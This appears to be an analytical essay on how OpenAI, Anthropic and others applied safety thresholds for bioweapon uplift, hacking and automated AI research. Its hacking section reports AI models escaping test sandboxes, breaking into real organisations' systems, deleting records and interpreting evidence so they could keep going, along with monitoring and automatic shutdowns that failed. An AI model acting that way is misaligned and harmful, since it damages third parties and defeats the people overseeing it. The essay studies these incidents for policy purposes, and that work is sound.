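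*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

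By the end of September, OpenAI wanted developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company offered initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

The threshold did have an effect, since OpenAI interrupted valuable work while racing its competitors. But the company was still working out its safeguards for the Critical level when it already had a Critical model and every week of delay was costly. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it decides what counts as adequate.

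## Help with biological weapons: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

AI companies had to apply their biology thresholds more than a year before OpenAI reached its Critical level for hacking. They also agreed more about biology than about most other dangers. By July 2025, every frontier developer's published safety framework mentioned it, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic explained this attention by noting that a virus can spread far beyond where it is released, and that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard laboratory kits and easily available equipment have removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect people.

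Anthropic and OpenAI both defined the dangerous ability in terms of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a tool than without it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) puts the threshold at a model that could "significantly assist" people with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, in getting, making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI set its High level at a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Neither company's policy put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", so testers had to decide what would count.

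### What the tests can show

The quickest test is to ask a model questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a set about virology on which human experts averaged 22.1%. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, its published account of the model's tests, Anthropic treated matching the experts as a warning sign. But an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten them, and Anthropic had released it with only its ordinary safeguards. Another set had 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic's threshold for alarm was a model doing at least as well as experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. So the first set no longer distinguished between models, and the second showed no progress. Even a high score doesn't show whether a beginner could use the answers.

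Companies also ask specialists to question a model at length. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days with the Claude 4 models, including versions that would not refuse dangerous requests. People who know the field can notice useful help, or a fatal mistake, that no quiz covers. But their verdict is the opinion of a few people, with no fixed pass mark. Unlike many novices, they also know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

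A trial comparing people with and without AI comes closest to measuring uplift, because it accounts for what people could have done with the internet alone. In most of these trials, participants have written a plan and experts have graded it. Writing a good plan is much easier than producing a working result, because laboratory work also requires materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people struggle to put into words. Laboratory trials can test some of that skill, but they are slow and expensive.

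Few companies had run either kind of trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic cites an early experiment, from 2023, in which attack plans written with AI were not significantly different from plans written with the internet alone. In 2024 it ran its own laboratory pilot, in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so the need for tacit knowledge may protect the public less than many experts had assumed, though a pilot with eight people is far too small to settle that.

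### The first activations

Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had decided to do so after releasing Sonnet 3.7, before it knew how the next model would perform. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and it expected to learn from using them.

The main new evidence came from a written trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Those who had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, scored 42%, or 1.70 times as high as the internet-only group.

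Anthropic had worked out beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below both figures, and every participant had made at least one critical error. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

That was a sensible reading of a small trial. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both average scores. Within those margins, the uplift from Opus 4 could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, so the trial could not show whether the model was acceptable or dangerous. The same calculation gives Sonnet 4 an uplift of up to 4.4, yet Anthropic released it with the ordinary safeguards.

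Anthropic could defend treating the two models differently because other tests also suggested that Opus 4 was more dangerous. On two long virology tasks, it considered a score below 50% reassuring and one above 80% alarming. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%. The Deloitte specialists thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, and that Sonnet 4 helped somewhat, but not enough to matter. But neither of Sonnet 4's virology scores was in the reassuring range, so the decision depended on judgement as well as on the thresholds set in advance.

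Ho and Berg (2025) soon questioned whether tests like these measure the danger at all, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic did not claim that the tests had proved the danger, and in a companion report on the safeguards it called the possibility that AI could help individuals make such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level, although it also acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

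### Who has to prove what

Both companies had shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy required its staff to show that a model was safe enough, so an uplift of 2.53 was enough to require stricter safeguards for Opus 4. If the policy had required stricter safeguards only after somebody had shown that a model was dangerous, the same result would have allowed Opus 4 to be released with the ordinary ones.

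The choice between these rules matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for new capabilities. If a company has to act only when tests find a danger, it can benefit from weak tests, because missing the danger leaves it free to carry on. If it has to act whenever danger can't be ruled out, weak tests leave it having to take precautions, so it has a reason to pay for better ones.

The disadvantage is that safeguards become hard to remove. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might return to its ordinary safeguards if further testing cleared Opus 4. But clearing a model means proving that it lacks a dangerous capability, which gets harder with each new model.

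The safeguards were fairly narrow. Additional AI models, called classifiers, checked users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked certain material about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around them and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also protected the model's weights more tightly, mainly against criminals and terrorists, since it didn't claim it could stop the most capable states.

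### A trial in a real laboratory

A month after Anthropic activated its safeguards, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues began a much larger test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had already received four hours of training in using AI.

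For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. Their five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its known genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

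The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The study's main question, set in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

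The results on individual tasks showed some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

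Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. This analysis makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

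The participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. A trained biologist might have noticed these errors, but the participants generally couldn't. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyze, and those who used AI most did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody do them. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

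The trial was also too small. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but fewer did. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. Even if the danger had been real, this 153-person trial would probably not have given proof to a company that required it before acting.

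### Were the safeguards of 2025 a false alarm?

The trial offers a partial check because it used models without those safeguards. The upper limit of 2.62 is just below 2.8, the uplift Anthropic had considered acceptable. By that comparison, Opus 4 did not need the level 3 safeguards.

The comparison is loose, though. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which attackers might lack, and did not have to buy materials or combine the steps into one project. Attackers would have to do both, and AI might help them. Attackers could also study at home, which the trial's rules forbade, and work for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Still, it is the best public evidence on those models and suggests that Anthropic acted early.

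The study's null result in 2025 gives much less reassurance about later models, and it can't rule out uplift from them. Wrong DNA sequences and materials partly held back the AI group, and models can improve at both. Hong and colleagues mention a newer system specialised in biology that makes far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences. Beginners may also get better at using AI, and companies may connect models to tools that automate laboratory work.

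### The zone of ambiguity

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were released during the trial. METR's time horizon for software has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If models' biology skills had grown that fast, they would have increased 3.5-fold between the first session and publication, but nobody knows whether biology skills grow at that pace.

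Anthropic had helped sponsor the trial. Six days after the results appeared, it published its rewritten policy, in which it complained about the "zone of ambiguity" between quick tests that models now pass and slow trials that finish too late.

A company that waited for such a trial before acting would have to include the whole trial in its response time. At 131 days per doubling, those eight months would require a trigger at about 28% of the dangerous level, even if the safeguards could start the day after the trial ended. A company that acts when it can't rule out danger can add the safeguards first, which removes the trial from its response time, and then run the trial to find out whether to keep them.

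### From "cannot rule out" to "has"

Anthropic's language has become firmer since 2025, when it said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed safeguards. In 2026 it wrote that it would treat Claude Mythos 5, a much stronger model, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, the lower of Anthropic's two capability levels in this area. It judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had this capability.

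The harder decisions are now about the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. The company has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to make a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It compares the team's prospects with what the team could do using only the best AI of 2023. The fixed date is useful because a company that compared each model only with the one before could pass the threshold in small steps without noticing.

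Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A test would have to be very good to distinguish significant help from the ability to replace a rare specialist.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. According to a summary on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the new ones. Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the estimates behind the rating for new weapons. Anthropic put the chance that any one capable group would try to make a new weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody would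 then release the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

Multiplying these figures gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 (2%) per decade, which are ten times higher, as would be expected with ten such groups. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the result is closer to a structured guess than a measurement. Mowshowitz thought several of the inputs were too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release, and pointed out that even 2% per decade would be a very serious risk for an event worse than COVID-19.

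The same report disclosed that the classifiers had not been running on some traffic from contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the classifiers, until April 2026. The traffic had been marked as internal and involved roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. It had acted in good time, but it failed for eleven months to notice that part of its response wasn't working.

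### A sudden step

Outsiders have mostly agreed with Anthropic that its models remain below the higher threshold, but they have less confidence in how it reached that conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the published evidence, accepted the conclusion but objected that it might depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the resources the model received, so the model's score may have understated its ability. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders early access to test for other dangers.

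Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026, and Anthropic again judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the system card. Teams used the model for 16 hours on research problems. On one, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time without it. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, so if a working day is eight hours, the teams worked about seven and a half times as fast. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

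However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited studies that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. It was very good at searching the literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas mattered. Because the higher threshold concerns replacing a specialist's judgement, these weaknesses are stronger evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than the speed of the work is against it.

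Mowshowitz agreed that this model was probably below the threshold, but asked what result would have put it above, which Anthropic had not made clear. The results had improved modestly with each model. Mowshowitz expected that one day somebody would find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, perhaps suddenly, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This doubt is well founded, because the reassurance comes almost entirely from the models' poor judgement, and a team might get around that with a better working method, without a new model. Testing the model as people use it today would not detect that improvement. Anthropic could partly remedy this by publishing, before the next test, the feasibility score at which it would treat the threshold as crossed. It did something similar in 2025 with its figures of 2.8 and 5.

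### Can caution persuade anyone else?

A company that acts without proof has difficulty convincing others to do the same. In its review of its own policy, Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A government asked to impose costs on every developer will want to know that the danger is real, and the most cautious company can only answer that it isn't sure.

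It would also have come later, possibly after an attack. People also need less proof when they are asked to give up less. Anthropic found that it could run its level 3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", and its early tests suggested that the classifiers would need only moderate extra computing. Other companies could copy such measures without first agreeing on how large the danger was, and some did. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry safety report that found several leading developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

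This answer works well for the lower threshold but less well for the higher one, because the research that could lead to a new weapon looks much more like ordinary biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, and only later cut these interventions by about 85%. The company could evidently withstand this, but many of the people who lost access were presumably students, doctors and researchers with harmless questions. With version 5.2, Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on the public model and invited biomedical research organisations to apply for the less restricted one (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

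## AI hacking ability: a hazard the frameworks treated differently

A model with network access can carry out a hacking attack itself, whereas someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work. Hacking skill also has an everyday legitimate use, since security teams find and repair the flaws that criminals look for. OpenAI set danger levels for hacking in advance and Anthropic decided not to, so comparing the two companies gives a rough idea of what a threshold changes.

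### The written rules

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applied its High and Critical levels to hacking as well as to biology. It also described how a model inside the company that could hack and work for long periods without direction might get past monitoring and out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where developers run untrusted code. That could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". The framework therefore required safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI used it on a large scale internally.

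Anthropic's May 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but cyber operations were the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed more investigation. Anthropic promised to keep assessing the risk instead of "prespecifying particular thresholds and safeguards today", and meant to define them in a later version.

By July 2026 it had not. Anthropic's policy then had four rows in its table of thresholds: known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in important positions, and automated research. The separate list had disappeared, and the changelog doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the policy concentrates on the worst outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts lower, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions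 of dollars in damage, and a cyberattack could reach that level more easily.

### The argument from defence

In a 2025 policy, Anthropic gave a reason for treating hacking differently. By the time models could hack well, it wrote, evidence might show that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same ability. For biological and chemical weapons, it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

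The contrast is partly fair. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days and send the repair to every customer, while a new vaccine takes months at best. But a repair protects only the people who install it. Suppose defenders get a model *w* months before attackers have one as good, and need *r* months to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair. The head start protects them only if *r* is smaller than *w*. If *w* is four months, a bank that needs one month is safe, but a hospital that needs twelve is exposed for eight.

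OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defence. It also lists decades-old problems, including insecure software and underfunded maintenance, which are good reasons to expect a large *r*.

The argument from defence therefore supports giving defenders the skill first. It is a poor argument for having no threshold, because somebody still has to decide when a model is good enough to need a staged release. Anthropic's entry mentioned tiered access and phased releases as options. The argument also covers only attacks that people intend, and in 2026 models repeatedly broke into systems nobody had asked them to attack.

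### How fast the scores rose

One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden information. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate on such exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% by November. In December OpenAI was planning as though any new model might be High, even though it had not yet finished those models, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

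By August some of the tests had become too easy. OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the test material had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

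On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. About six months had passed since its first High model, less time than the novice biology trial took from its first session to publication. A company that began designing its Critical safeguards on reaching High would have had about six months to finish them.

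OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, leaving about one attempt in twelve for other safeguards to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time.

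Anthropic also added safeguards against misuse for hacking to its released models, including classifiers on Claude Fable 5, although its policy had no threshold for hacking. This may have been a good judgement, but without a stated level of ability that calls for safeguards, outsiders cannot tell whether they came early or late.

### Removing attack material before release

The Chinese developer Moonshot can't rely on classifiers or restricted access because it publishes its models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without those safeguards. Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

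The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Most of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Still, the reported aim was to limit misuse, and Moonshot acted before it published the weights, the only stage at which it could. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates their publication to 4 November.

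### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced so that the tests would show the models' full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

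On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

All four cases took place in exercises built by one outside testing company. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records.

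Other developers had similar accidents. Meta disclosed one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and The Indian Express reported three break-ins by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

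A biology test can use a harmless microbe, so a model can show its skill without anyone making a weapon. In a hacking test, the model performs the dangerous act itself, and it is an exercise only because the target is isolated. Testers also turn off safeguards and give the model plenty of time so that they can measure its full ability. In Anthropic's incidents, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. And because software provides much of the isolation, a model that is better at attacking software is also harder to contain. A laboratory that tests increasingly dangerous microbes doesn't have this problem, because microbes don't search for ways to escape.

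Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 it initially reviewed. Companies now run so many tests that accidents this rare will still happen.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue and by pursuing their tasks recklessly. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. In one simulated repeat of an incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the test may not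 predict what they would do elsewhere.

The companies had protected their customers' use of the models better than their own tests. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, and OpenAI believes that the protections on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had foreseen in its framework that a model might escape, but it later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

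Other companies' frameworks shared this weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Most of the companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified.

### What made OpenAI stop

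OpenAI responded several times in 2026, sometimes to a threshold and sometimes to an event.

| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Paused frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | The incident |
| 7 August | Tightened controls on Astra and paused any Astra work that did not yet meet them | The threshold, because tests could not rule out the Critical level |
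| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held its largest run until 28 August | The incident, together with the evidence about Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped one training run, then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |
| 18 November | Published rules for research, internal use and release | Mainly the lessons of these incidents |

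OpenAI responded to the threshold quickly but only partially. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development, as its framework required. The framework required a "halt", but only until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day, so it could continue any Astra work that already met them.

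In August OpenAI also set a time limit for responding to worrying activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

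The September escape tested this arrangement. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, well within the limit, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The whole response took nearly three times the hour that the August rule allowed.

OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that its training was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as writing that this argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The event proved the assumption wrong, so the argument no longer justified continuing. This suggests a useful kind of trigger. A company could list the assumptions its safety depends on and agree beforehand to stop if one fails, without anyone having to define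 a dangerous level of skill.

Training resumed after 11 days, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved this work offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found further weaknesses, including new paths to the internet. This was valuable, but the exercise again relied on models that were good at escaping.

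OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the November rules, which require containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job must stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This addresses the fault that let the September run continue for hours. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and in September the model had 15 minutes before monitoring raised the alarm.

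OpenAI restricted one model when a test result approached the threshold, but stopped whole kinds of work after each escape. This makes some sense, because an escape shows that at least one safeguard is broken, which a high score doesn't. But a company that waits for an escape before acting has no warning. OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from these incidents because the models mostly kept to their assigned tasks and the known damage was limited. A more capable model that escaped with a broader aim might do far more damage in two and a half hours.

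## Automated AI research: a threshold met by forecast

Developers worry about a model that is good at AI research because it could lead sooner to models that are more dangerous, even if it is itself no better than earlier models at designing a virus or breaking into a bank. One reason Anthropic gives for watching AI research in particular is that faster progress there could make every other threat in its policy develop "very quickly".

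With a total delay of nine months and an indicator that doubles every seven months, a trigger at 41% of the dangerous level is just early enough. If AI tools double the pace of research, the indicator doubles every three and a half months, and the trigger should have been at 17%. Doubling the pace squares the fraction for any hazard, so a company that set all its triggers correctly for the original pace could find them all late at once. The better models this research produces might then speed up research again, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

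### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It covered systems that could "significantly advance AI development", because such systems might improve faster than the company could test them. Anthropic also saw them as an early warning that AI might soon automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Anthropic could in principle test for the lower level by giving a model a junior researcher's tasks, but the higher level is much harder to test because it concerns the progress of a whole company.

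The version in force since 8 July 2026 has a single threshold, which no longer mentions an entry-level researcher. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now the company assesses only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to judge.

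Anthropic adjusted the definition in April and again in July. The July revision established that AI would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress from slowing down, because the forces slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's help. Suppose that capabilities used to grow 9-fold a year, but would now grow only 3-fold without AI. If AI kept growth at 9-fold, the company would make progress in one year that would take two without AI, but this would not cross the threshold.

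That choice is defensible because, in this example, the other hazards arrive no sooner than they would have at the old pace. But it would let a company come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Two ways to cross the line

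A model crosses the July threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. No model seems to have done this. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and got something plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027.

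The other way to meet the threshold is through faster progress, even if people still do much of the work. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that general AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it ever sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes largely from automation rather than more staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

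In the policy's worked example, a developer might use 3 times as much computing power in an ordinary year and make its algorithms 3 times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold is *g*².

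### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the work

Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is a different thing, and its own example shows the size of the difference. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27 in the 81-fold increase. That equals three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

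Getting there takes more than three times the work, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which the two inputs matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Doubling the labour raises the rate by only about 41%, which lifts overall growth from 9-fold to about 14-fold a year, far short of 81-fold. These figures assume that labour and computing power count equally. If labour counted for only a third, tripling the rate would take 27 times as much labour.

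Cotra allows for an algorithmic speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would by now have to be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Each researcher would then do ten days' worth of thinking, typing and reading every day, which is worth considerably more than having ten times as many researchers.

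Anthropic staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. Cotra thinks this fits surprisingly well, though it may be a coincidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that the company would then have to be indifferent between having its AI tools and having staff who could fit four hours of work into every hour without them. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely.

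The amount of code a company produces is also a poor measure of its research progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, analysed how much Anthropic's rising code output could reveal about its research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the work done in the other half, even instant coding can only double what the researcher finishes.

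### From February to August

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its first risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think the evidence supported it.

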